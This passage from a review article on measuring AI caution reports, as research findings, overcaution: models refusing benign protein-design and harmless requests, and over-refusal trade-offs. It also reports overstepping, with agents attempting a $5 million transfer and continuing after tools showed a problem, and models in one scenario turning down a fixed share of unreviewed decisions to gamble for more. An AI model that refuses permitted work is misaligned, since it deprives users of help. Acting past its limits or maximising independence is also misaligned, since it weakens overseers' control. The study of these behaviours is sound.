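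Pooling the datasets also mixes the effect of accuracy with differences between tasks, because each stated accuracy belongs to a particular rule about particular cases. If a model is more cautious about toxic comments than about hotel bookings, and the comment rules are more accurate, the pooled line will be flatter than the curve for either dataset. GPT-5-mini's line also lacks the film data, which its provider's content filter blocked, while GPT-5-nano's line includes them.

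Overall, every model handed over less often as accuracy rose, but several curves rose and fell along the way. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggest that these models respond to something besides accuracy or that their decisions are noisy. A gap as large as the 38 points between the two GPT-5 models probably reflects a real difference in caution, but the order of the models above 90% is much less certain.

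### How accurate the models think they are

The researchers also ran the scenarios without stating an accuracy, so the models had to rely on their own estimates. If a model hands over 30% of decisions both when no accuracy is stated and when the stated accuracy is 85%, the researchers infer that its estimate of its own accuracy is 85%.

By this measure, the models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Models were overconfident in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on Wikipedia comments.

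A model's self-confidence didn't predict its threshold. Mixtral was the most confident model and also one of the two most cautious. However, the self-estimates come from the same escalation curves as the thresholds, so they have the same weaknesses. On a nearly flat curve, a small change in the escalation rate produces a large change in the inferred belief, and on a curve that rises and falls, several accuracies match the same rate.

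Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, avoided some of these problems by fitting a logistic curve to individual decisions. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. They used separate questions to adjust these probabilities to match the model's accuracy. They then repeated the original questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

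GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its threshold was about 77% confidence. The switch from abstaining to answering was gradual. According to the fitted slope, the model would abstain 73% of the time at 57% confidence and 27% of the time at 97%. Confidence was by far the best predictor the researchers tried, but it left most of the variation between decisions unexplained. The prompt encouraged caution with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, so the 77% threshold may not apply to other prompts.

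Kumaran and colleagues also changed confidence directly in another model, Gemma 3 27B, through activation steering. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. This resembles changing μ in the cost rule. They attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model acts on its confidence. The 67% figure may be too high, because their measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, which is close to the decision itself.

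### Telling a model the costs

A model with the wrong threshold might only need to know how bad a mistake is compared with escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which puts the threshold at 75%. They also let the models reason for longer, and scored how often each one made the better choice under that threshold.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
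|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen benefited only from the combination, which suggests that it couldn't use the costs without reasoning. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because it reasons a little even at its lowest setting. The scores don't distinguish overly cautious mistakes from overly bold ones, so a model that scores 78.8% could still lean toward either.

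The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. The trained model made almost no mistakes at ratios from 2 to 50, even on the film task, which wasn't in its training data. The one error they describe occurred in a tie, where acting and escalating had the same expected cost.

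Training taught the model the arithmetic of weighing costs, but not how to estimate its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and continued with the calculation. Its score fell to about 84% overall. At extreme cost ratios, the invented figure rarely changed the decision because the threshold was so far away. At a ratio of 50, for example, any accuracy below 98% means handing over. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the model got only 48% to 68% of decisions right.

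Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested models that had to supply their own probabilities. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining scored zero. Answering with confidence c is then worthwhile if

c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

This is Chow's rule again, except that a correct answer now earns a reward. A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 100 gives 99%.

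The researchers raised the penalty to 100 on three sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics to the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, but the models hardly abstained more often. On the expert questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% at penalties of 10 or more, where it should have answered only if it was at least 91% sure. Its decisions agreed with the rule 19% of the time. Telling the model explicitly to use its confidence when deciding changed little.

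When Wang and colleagues applied the rule to the models' stated confidences, all ten models in their main comparison scored better on these questions. But every score stayed below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The models were overconfident as well as unresponsive to the penalty, so correcting only their thresholds would not have been enough.

GPT-5-nano escalated readily in *Act or Escalate?* but almost never abstained here, although in both tests the model had to decide whether to rely on its own answer. One difference is that escalating passes the question to someone who can answer it, while abstaining leaves it unanswered. The wording of the prompt also matters. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold. With their first prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then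 tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%.

### Pairs of tasks instead of a sweep

An agent is seldom told how likely it is to be right, so it has to notice for itself that a request is unclear or a tool has failed. *AgentAbstain* tests this with pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, which makes it wrong to act in one of them. The pairs show whether the agent switches from acting to holding back, but they can't locate a threshold.

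An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and random choices would get at most 25% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have carried out and correctly held back on 59% of the others, so most failures came from acting when they should have held back.

Under the cost rule, an agent should need more confidence before taking an action that is hard to undo. About half of the pairs involve changing something, such as deleting files or sending money, and the other half only require a report. When the agents should have held back, they refused or asked in 63% of responses to the first group and 62% of responses to the second. The two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stakes, but it shows no sign of extra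 caution in the first group.

In one task, a user asked for a $5 million transfer from a personal account containing $4,825. Three models attempted the transfer, and it failed only because the account lacked the funds.

Some problems become visible only while the agent is working. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, the agent carried on after a tool had returned evidence of the problem. Liu and colleagues see this mainly as a failure to comply, not a lack of awareness. Some agents did mention a restriction and then ignore it, but an agent can also fail to recognise the evidence in a tool's output.

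The agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, can also affect how cautious the model is. In a different framework, Opus 4.7 held back on 92% of the tasks that called for it, up from 79%, but completed only 70% of the others, down from 76%. GPT-5.5 hardly changed. A threshold measured in one framework may therefore not apply in another.

### Steepness, position and stakes

A model's caution could still follow a general pattern across tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min et al., 2026) compared six models and 100 people on flying a drone through wind, prioritizing patients and investing money. Each model and person rated the risk from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five levels from cautious to aggressive. For each model and task, the researchers fitted a curve relating decisions to perceived risk. The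 curve's steepness measures how strongly the model responds to risk, and the area under it measures how bold the model is overall.

Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues left Grok 4 out when they reported perfect agreement, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Even so, the probability that some five of the six models would keep the same order in all three tasks by chance is at most about 1 in 2,400.

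Steepness didn't carry over between tasks. On FLIPACT the reverse was true, and discriminability carried over to most other tests while the criterion hardly did. But the two studies measured different things, since Sun and colleagues related decisions to the model's own risk ratings, while FLIPACT uses a calculated score. In the drone task, the models also rated the danger only after the flight, so the outcome may have influenced the rating.

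The threshold can move even when the order of the models is stable, because every model may become more cautious as the stakes rise. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, tested this with choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. They varied the sure amount in 41 steps, asked each question 50 times and looked for the amount at which a model was indifferent between the two options. The reference is the gamble's average payoff, where a risk-neutral model would be indifferent.

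| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |

The discount is how far below the average payoff the model switched. For a gamble worth $10 million on average, Sonnet 5 would have settled for about $7.6 million. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the average at every scale. Testing these models only at $10 would therefore underestimate the caution of the first four at higher stakes. Some of that caution may be sensible, since a second $5 million is worth less to most people than the first.

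For some models, the switch point also depended on who would receive the payoff. In a version with tokens instead of money, a risk-neutral model would switch at 9.5 tokens. Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 when playing for itself and at 7.8 when playing for a person, while Opus 5 switched at 9.1 and 8.0, respectively. Four of the nine models made no meaningful distinction between the two cases. Most of the leading models switched abruptly, within one step of the sure amount, so the position of their curves can be estimated much more precisely than the steepness.

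In one scenario, an AI system could accept a fixed share of decisions to make without human review, or gamble on a framework that would allow either 80% or 10%, an average of 45%. In one run, Opus 5 accepted a fixed 14%, arguing that oversight catches its errors and that independence isn't something to maximise. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a fixed 34% because the gamble's average was higher. Opus 5 was extremely cautious by the numerical reference, but that reference is based on the assumption that more independence is better, which the people relying on the system may not accept.

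Mikaelson and colleagues couldn't estimate a usable profile for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 because so many of its calls ended in refusals. In the same scenario about independence, 89% of calls ended in refusals when the prompt described the gamble first, compared with only 1% when it described the fixed share first.

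## Where language models start to refuse

Refusal is the cautious response that researchers have studied most in language models. To measure over-refusal, they usually collect requests that a model should answer and calculate the share it refuses. This share measures how often the model is too cautious with those requests, but not how risky a request has to be before the model starts refusing.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. One safe question is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, quote Llama 2 declining to help "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process". Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were reacting to particular words instead of the meaning of the request.

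Cui, Chiang and colleagues built *OR-Bench* (2024) by having a language model turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound harmful, which produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories. They count a refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer exists. That definition covers both a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods, so the over-refusal rate averages over requests of quite different risk.

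Both tests are now mainly of historical interest, and some models refuse almost none of their harmless requests. When Al Hasan and Biswas tested Qwen-2.5-72B, it refused none of the safe XSTest questions and 0.3% of the OR-Bench ones. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the test. Airavata, an Indian model, refused more harmless requests than the European model Teuken on OR-Bench (41% against 4.6%) but fewer on XSTest (1.6% against 11.1%).

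### No halfway point between two requests

Nobody knows how to raise the risk of a request by a measured amount, the way a tester can widen a gap by 20 cm. A question about killing a snake might fall between one about killing a Python process and one about killing a person, but it isn't clear whether it falls halfway. Changing the target also changes the likely purpose, the legality and the wording, so a model that refuses one version may be responding to any of these.

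Researchers have tried several substitutes for a physical scale: writing riskier versions of the same task, sorting separate requests by harm, rewording a single request, and measuring where requests lie in the network's internal representations.

### The same task with riskier targets

The biology benchmark *RefusalBench*, from May 2026, comes closest to an input sweep. It has 47 protein-design tasks, each in a benign, a borderline and a dual-use version, and Weidener and colleagues gave every version to 19 models five times. They also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts, which ask for help making something more dangerous and have no medical or defensive purpose. These prompts are not part of the matched sets but extend the scale at the risky end.

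The table shows eight of the models. Youden's J is the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of benign requests it refuses. It is 1 for a model that refuses every risky request and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often.

| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
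| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
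| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Only four of the 19 models cross a 50% refusal rate within the matched versions. Grok 4.20, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 cross it between the benign and borderline levels. Kimi, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refuse more than half of the prompts at every matched level, and the other twelve models refuse less than half. Four of those twelve (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Nemotron 3 Super, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.7) cross 50% between the dual-use and openly harmful prompts.

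Overall refusal rates on the matched prompts range from 0.1% to 94.6% in the paper's abstract and from 0.6% to 94.9% in part of its results. The paper defines refusal in more than one way, which may explain the difference. A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how well it distinguishes the versions. Grok has the highest J on the matched prompts but ranks seventh by refusal rate, while Kimi refuses most often and hardly distinguishes the versions.

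Within one family of models, J can fall as the refusal rate rises. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about a third of the benign prompts, and Opus 4.7 refused 77%. All three refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7's extra refusals brought no gain at that level, and J fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it too depends on both how well a model separates the versions and how readily it refuses. Measured by d′, Opus 4.5 separates them at least as well as Grok, which suggests that Grok's lead in J comes from refusing less readily. J also excludes the borderline prompts, of which Grok refused 54% and Opus 4.5 refused 92%.

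Refusal also depends on the kind of task. When Weidener and colleagues pooled the four Claude models, refusals of benign prompts ranged from 10% for predicting a protein's structure to 84% for designing an enzyme, and reached 100% in a category with only three tasks. For writing analysis scripts, the models refused 27% of benign, 35% of borderline and all dual-use prompts. A single risk threshold would therefore hide that these models start to mostly refuse one level later for scripts than for most other tasks, and that they mostly refuse even benign prompts for enzyme design.

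### Whether refusing was right

The J for dual-use prompts is calculated as if a model should refuse them. But these prompts are still set in legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be a first step towards an antidote. If a model should help with such work, the Claude models' 100% refusal rate is a fault and Gemini's 17% is closer to right.

The J for openly harmful prompts avoids this assumption, and it changes the order of the models considerably. Grok stays first, Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth to second, and Nemotron 3 Super rises to third as its J goes from 0.064 to 0.889. The Claude models' J values don't change, because these models refuse every prompt in both risky groups and lose points only on the benign prompts.

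GPT-5.4 Mini is the only model whose J falls sharply. It appears to refuse dual-use prompts more often than openly harmful ones, but the researchers detected refusals differently in the two groups. Three language models judged the responses to the dual-use prompts, while a program searched the responses to the harmful ones for refusal phrases. GPT-5.4 Mini often deflects requests without openly declining them, which a phrase search can miss.

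Choosing between the two versions of J means choosing a reference threshold, either somewhere below dual-use research or somewhere above it. Weidener and colleagues say experts would have to judge whether each refusal was warranted. Until experts do, the refusals of benign prompts are the best evidence of over-caution, since those prompts concern human proteins with no biosecurity flags.

An unrelated benchmark, also called *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, EACL 2026), has a built-in reference threshold. It tests whether models refuse to answer from a flawed source text, not whether they refuse dangerous requests. The researchers start with questions that a text answers clearly, then introduce one of six kinds of flaw, such as a contradiction or a missing fact, at low, medium or high intensity. The model should answer at low intensity, where a competent reader can still work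 out the answer, and refuse at medium or high intensity.

Models should therefore start refusing between low and medium intensity, and a model that refuses at low intensity is over-cautious. Some of the more than 30 models refused over 60% of the answerable questions. But the levels are only ranked, since each uses about ten different ways of introducing a given kind of flaw. A refusal also counts as correct only if the model names the right kind of flaw, so a model can score low because it refused but gave the wrong reason.

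### Half an answer

A model can also give a partial answer to a risky request. In the biology test, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 16% of the dual-use prompts in full. Grok refused almost all the others, but Gemini gave partial answers to 64% of the prompts, so their refusal rates differ by 65 percentage points.

Weidener and colleagues found this pattern in nine of the 18 models they class as frontier. All nine refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answered at least a tenth of them. Only a third of these partial answers came with a safety-related reason, so not all of them are signs of caution. The researchers also haven't assessed how much help the answers contain. Some may be complete instructions with a warning, and others only harmless background.

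Sometimes a partial answer is best. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues) scores "safe completion" on borderline health questions, meaning that the model gives as much general guidance as possible without enabling harm. To include such answers, a tester can fit one curve for the probability that a model gives any help and another for the probability that it answers fully. The distance between the two curves' thresholds is the range over which the model gives only partial help.

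### A filter outside the model

A refusal can come from a separate filter that the provider places before or after the language model to block requests or answers. In Weidener and colleagues' test, every time a Claude model refused an openly harmful prompt, the response was a notice from such a filter. On the matched prompts, 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals gave the same reason, safety policy. In a follow-up with four other system prompts, the overall refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies.

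Weidener and colleagues therefore describe their Claude results as measurements of the service, which combines the model with whatever filters Anthropic uses. A customer's request fails either way, but a developer needs to know whether the model or a filter refused it, because retraining the model would not move a threshold that a filter sets. The rise in refusals from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 could come from a change in the filter, in the model or in both.

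### Can a model foresee its own refusals?

If models could accurately predict their own refusals, testers could find where they start to refuse by asking them. In April 2026, Gondil tested whether they can, using 300 requests at five levels of harm. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and stated its confidence. It then received the same request in a new conversation, with no record of its prediction.

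Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. These averages include many easy cases, and accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Each request had three wordings, so always predicting the more common outcome for a mixed request would be right two thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 was about that accurate, and Llama was no better.

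The predictions also tended to be too cautious. Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and an answer only 3 times. Its error rate was highest, at 21%, for level 4 requests ("likely harmful"), compared with 9% for the borderline requests at level 3. A tester who asked this model where it starts to refuse would therefore place the threshold at too low a level of harm. GPT-5.2 erred about equally in both directions.

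Some models' confidence ratings help identify doubtful cases. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating for 85% of requests, and those predictions were right 98.3% of the time. Llama's highest-confidence predictions were right only 76.3% of the time, and GPT-5.2 gave the highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions. A tester could use Sonnet 4.5's predictions to skip the clear cases, but would still have to run the requests near the point where the model starts to refuse.

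The results also depend on whether partial refusals, in which a model declines one thing and offers another, count as refusals. Gondil counted them. Counting only full refusals lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 88.9% to 56.8% but hardly changed Llama's, because Llama rarely refuses in part.

### The same request in other words

Rewording a request should leave its risk unchanged, so a consistent model would give the same response to every version. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, took 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar collections and generated five rewordings of each. About 10,000 prompts passed their filters. All were meant to be harmless, so they counted every refusal as a mistake.

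Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of these prompts. To see whether the refusals were consistent, the researchers compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had answered. They combined differences in how the model represents the words, the probabilities it assigns to them and how well it predicts the text into a score. If the score reached 0.75, they called the refusal confused. By this measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

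That hundredfold difference comes from a modest gap in the underlying scores, which average 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen. The cut-off lies just above Mistral's average, which magnifies the gap. Anonto and colleagues chose the cut-off and the weights by trying different settings.

The score also may not measure inconsistency. It rises when the model processes two prompts more differently, which could reflect a real difference between them. The comparison prompts don't have to be rewordings of the refused one, and the filter for rewordings accepted fairly loose matches. A program labelled the refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", which can also appear in answers.

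For Mistral, confused refusals were more common among low-risk prompts with close rewordings (59%) than among risky-looking ones (28%). This is one of the study's more interesting results, but the percentages come from only about 32 and 18 refusals.

It is simpler to count how often the response changes between wordings of one request, as in Gondil's counts of mixed requests. The wording can affect a single run, as a simulator's random seed can, so a tester should use several wordings at each level of risk. Otherwise, a chance refusal can change the level at which the model appears to start refusing.

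### Distances inside the network

A language model converts each request into a long list of numbers, which can provide a continuous scale that the text lacks. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) plots the numbers from the last layer after the final word of each request, reduced to two dimensions. Harmful and benign requests formed separate clusters, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse often lay near the boundary between them.

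The researchers then calculated the direction that leads from harmful requests to over-refused ones. From a new set of harmless rewrites, they kept those whose shift from the original harmful request most closely followed this direction. LLaMA2-7B refused 6% of the original English pool but 61% of the selected requests, so the same model's over-refusal rate can differ tenfold depending on how close the test requests lie to its boundary. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose only from 1.6% to 2.1%.

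The large increase for LLaMA2 doesn't prove that distance from the boundary causes refusals. Requests that several models had refused define the direction, so moving along it should increase refusals almost by design. Plotting the refusal rate against the score would be a stronger test and would show whether the model has a threshold on this scale.

Even then, the threshold would be hard to compare across models, because each model arranges requests in its own way. The scale also has no natural reference threshold, since a request's position inside the network doesn't determine whether it deserves an answer. Pan and colleagues' method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which most commercial providers don't offer, and it assumes that a straight line separates the groups well enough.

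The selected requests were more useful for finding over-refusal than for reducing it. Training LLaMA2 on them lowered its refusal rate on the new benchmark from 32.6% to 31.8%, compared with 32.3% after training on randomly chosen requests.

### Training on both sides of the line

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) got a larger effect in *Safety for Whom?* by training on pairs of requests. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and still answer factual questions about politics. The requests in each pair share a topic but differ in what the user wants to do, so each pair marks a point where the response should change from answering to refusing.

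Their results for training without such pairs show how far a threshold can move by accident. After training only on harmful political requests and refusals, one version of the model refused 85% of new harmful political requests, up from 9%. Its unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of the safe questions in XSTest, up from 2%, though most of those questions have nothing to do with politics.

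In a separate comparison, the researchers added about 5,000 benign requests from such pairs to the training data, then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs.

| Response to new pairs | Without benign counterparts | With benign counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request refused | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| Benign request refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Youden's J | 0.589 | 0.836 |

The trained model refuses slightly fewer harmful requests and far fewer benign ones. Its d′ rises from 1.8 to 2.9, so it has become better at telling the two kinds of request apart, at least for pairs of this sort. A general shift towards answering would not explain that rise.

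The evidence covers one topic and mainly one model. The test pairs came from an earlier set of prompts, but the same procedure generated them, so the model may have learned features of that procedure as well as the intended distinction. Like the task pairs in *AgentAbstain*, these pairs can't be used to locate a threshold.

### Do models that refuse more do less harm?

*OR-Bench* compared 32 models and found that safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal. The Claude models of the time were highest on both measures. This suggests that a developer has to accept more needless refusals to get a safer model.

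Al Hasan and Biswas reached a different conclusion in a May 2026 audit of what they describe as 21 open-weight models, many of them small and from earlier generations. They measured how often each model refused harmless requests and how often it gave harmful help, and found almost no correlation between the two (−0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, with 0.8% needless refusals and 0.2% harmful help on OR-Bench, while Airavata did badly on both, with 41% and 12%.

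Airavata has a large influence on this result because its over-refusal rate is more than three times that of any other model on OR-Bench. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published OR-Bench figures is about −0.38, so models that refuse more tend to help less with harmful requests. The rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is about −0.31 with Airavata included. With so few models, neither value is reliably different from zero, but both point in the same direction as the older result.

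A correlation across models also can't show what happens when a developer changes one model. Models will show a trade-off if they differ only in how readily they refuse, but if they differ mainly in how well they tell requests apart, the better ones will make fewer mistakes of both kinds. A group that varies in both ways can have a correlation near zero, even if every model faces a trade-off. López-Ávila and colleagues observed this trade-off in a single model when they trained it only on refusals, and they used paired data to greatly reduce it near the boundary.

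Measurement error may also have weakened the correlation in the audit. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every response. Across models and tests, the two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, but their rates of harmful help had a correlation of only 0.36. The judges disagreed mostly about partial answers and answers that began with a warning. Random errors in these judgements push a correlation towards zero, so the audit doesn't establish that over-refusal and harmful help are independent.

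## How thresholds compare with refusal and success rates

A refusal rate depends on how a policy responds to each input and on which inputs the test contains. On an axis where higher values make acting more warranted, let P(act | x) be the response curve and q(x) the density of test items at the value x. Then

refusal rate = ∫ [1 − P(act | x)] q(x) dx

A refusal rate is the average probability of refusing across the items in a test. If the test contains only items above the reference threshold, this average is the over-refusal rate. A success rate averages the probability of completing the task instead.

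### One policy, three rates

Suppose a policy refuses every request below 0.7 on an axis from 0 to 1. The reference threshold is 0.5, so the policy's threshold offset is +0.2. Three tests each spread their requests evenly over a different range above the reference.

| Range of the test | Part the policy refuses | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 40% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 80% |
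| 0.75 to 1.0 | none | 0% |

The threshold never changes, but a developer who switched from the widest test to the easiest one could report that over-refusal had disappeared.

If testers know where the requests lie on the scale, they can calculate the threshold from the refusal rate. On the widest test, the 40% refusal rate puts the threshold at 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.7, provided that the policy switches between refusing and acting sharply and only once. The 0% rate on the easiest test shows only that the threshold is no higher than 0.75. Tests of language models rarely report where the requests lie.

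The mix of inputs can also reverse which policy refuses more often. Suppose another policy refuses everything below 0.55 and a random 10% of everything above. On the widest test it refuses 19% of requests, less than half as many as the policy that switches at 0.7. On the easiest test it still refuses 10%, while the policy that switches at 0.7 refuses none. The order changes because the two refusal curves cross. If one policy refuses at least as often as another at every input, no mix can reverse their order.

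*Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) found that wording alone had a large effect on refusal rates. In one part of the study, models refused to recommend nursing homes 40% of the time and doctors 31% of the time. They never refused when asked for a list, but they refused 64% to 84% of the time when asked for advice or for someone to trust. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of wordings. It also depends on the benchmark. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports consistently more over-refusal on *XSTest*, whose safe questions look dangerous, than on prompts from Open Assistant.

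Success rates vary with the mix in the same way, and a low rate can reflect both caution and lack of skill, as it did for the driving agents.

### What a threshold leaves out

The averaging formula also shows why a threshold can't replace a rate. The policy that switches at 0.7 needlessly refuses requests only between 0.5 and 0.7. If 0.1% of users' requests fall in that range, it wrongly refuses 1,000 in every million, and if 5% do, 50,000. A developer who wants to know how often the policy wrongly refuses users needs a rate over real traffic.

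Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

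Difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them, predicted changes much less well than replayed traffic did. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed traffic gave the right direction in 92% of comparable cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 54%, close to chance. Over-refusal benchmarks also concentrate on difficult cases, so they may be similarly poor at predicting changes in how often users meet needless refusals. The study didn't test this, because its categories cover disallowed content and misaligned actions.

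Traffic rates also have weaknesses. In the same study, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes in users' conversations may be part of the reason, but OpenAI also updated its system prompts during those periods. For GPT-5.4, replays predicted the rates no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Outside testers usually can't see private traffic. When the researchers replayed WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, they correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would do better.

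A traffic rate needs a reference, as a threshold offset does, because someone has to decide which refusals in the traffic were needless. But it doesn't need an axis, and it exists even for policies without a threshold, such as BridgeDrive between the parked cars.

A tester who can place real cases on the axis can use the response curve to predict refusal or success rates. For example, averaging a driving agent's curve over the gap widths on a city's streets would predict how often it stops needlessly there. The tester could repeat the calculation with another city's gap widths, without new driving runs, as long as the scenes were similar.

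### What a second rate adds

Testers can correct many of the faults of a one-sided rate by counting both needless refusals and wrong actions. The table shows five invented policies, tested on inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a reference threshold of 0.5. The needless refusal rate is the share of inputs above 0.5 that a policy refuses, and the wrong action rate is the share of inputs below 0.5 on which it acts.

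| Policy | Needless refusals | Wrong actions | Balanced accuracy | Threshold offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: acts above 0.7 | 40% | 0% | 0.80 | +0.2 |
| Bold: acts above 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 0.80 | −0.2 |
| Always acts | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | none |
| Always refuses | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | none |
| Erratic: acts on a random 60% of inputs above 0.5 | 40% | 0% | 0.80 | 0 |

The policy that always acts ties for best if we count only needless refusals. Balanced accuracy ranks it last, tied with the policy that always refuses, and Youden's J gives the same order. Reporting the two error rates side by side also distinguishes the cautious policy from the bold one.

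Refusal and success rates don't distinguish the cautious policy from the erratic one; only the response curve does. The cautious policy needs a lower threshold. The erratic policy already switches in the right place but also refuses many clear cases, as a model might if certain harmless words triggered refusals.

Balanced accuracy and J depend on how difficult the test items are, but not on how many of them warrant action. For example, the cautious policy's balanced accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60 if every input lies within 0.25 of the reference, and rises to 1.00 if none does.

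The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a policy gives a higher score for acting to a random case that warrants action than to a random case that doesn't. Calculating it requires a graded score, such as the probability a model assigns to the answer Yes. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold at which the policy switches from caution to action, so it can't detect over-caution. When Dong and colleagues used distillation to make four models more likely to act, AUC changed by at most 0.02. A high AUC combined with many needless refusals suggests that the model can distinguish the cases and only needs a lower threshold for acting.

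*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found almost no correlation (−0.10) between how often they broke safety rules and how often they refused harmless instructions. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, models that refused more tended to break fewer rules (correlations of −0.89 and −0.82). The study included only seven models from each family, but the pattern suggests that combining families can hide a trade-off within each one.

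### Whether a score measures caution

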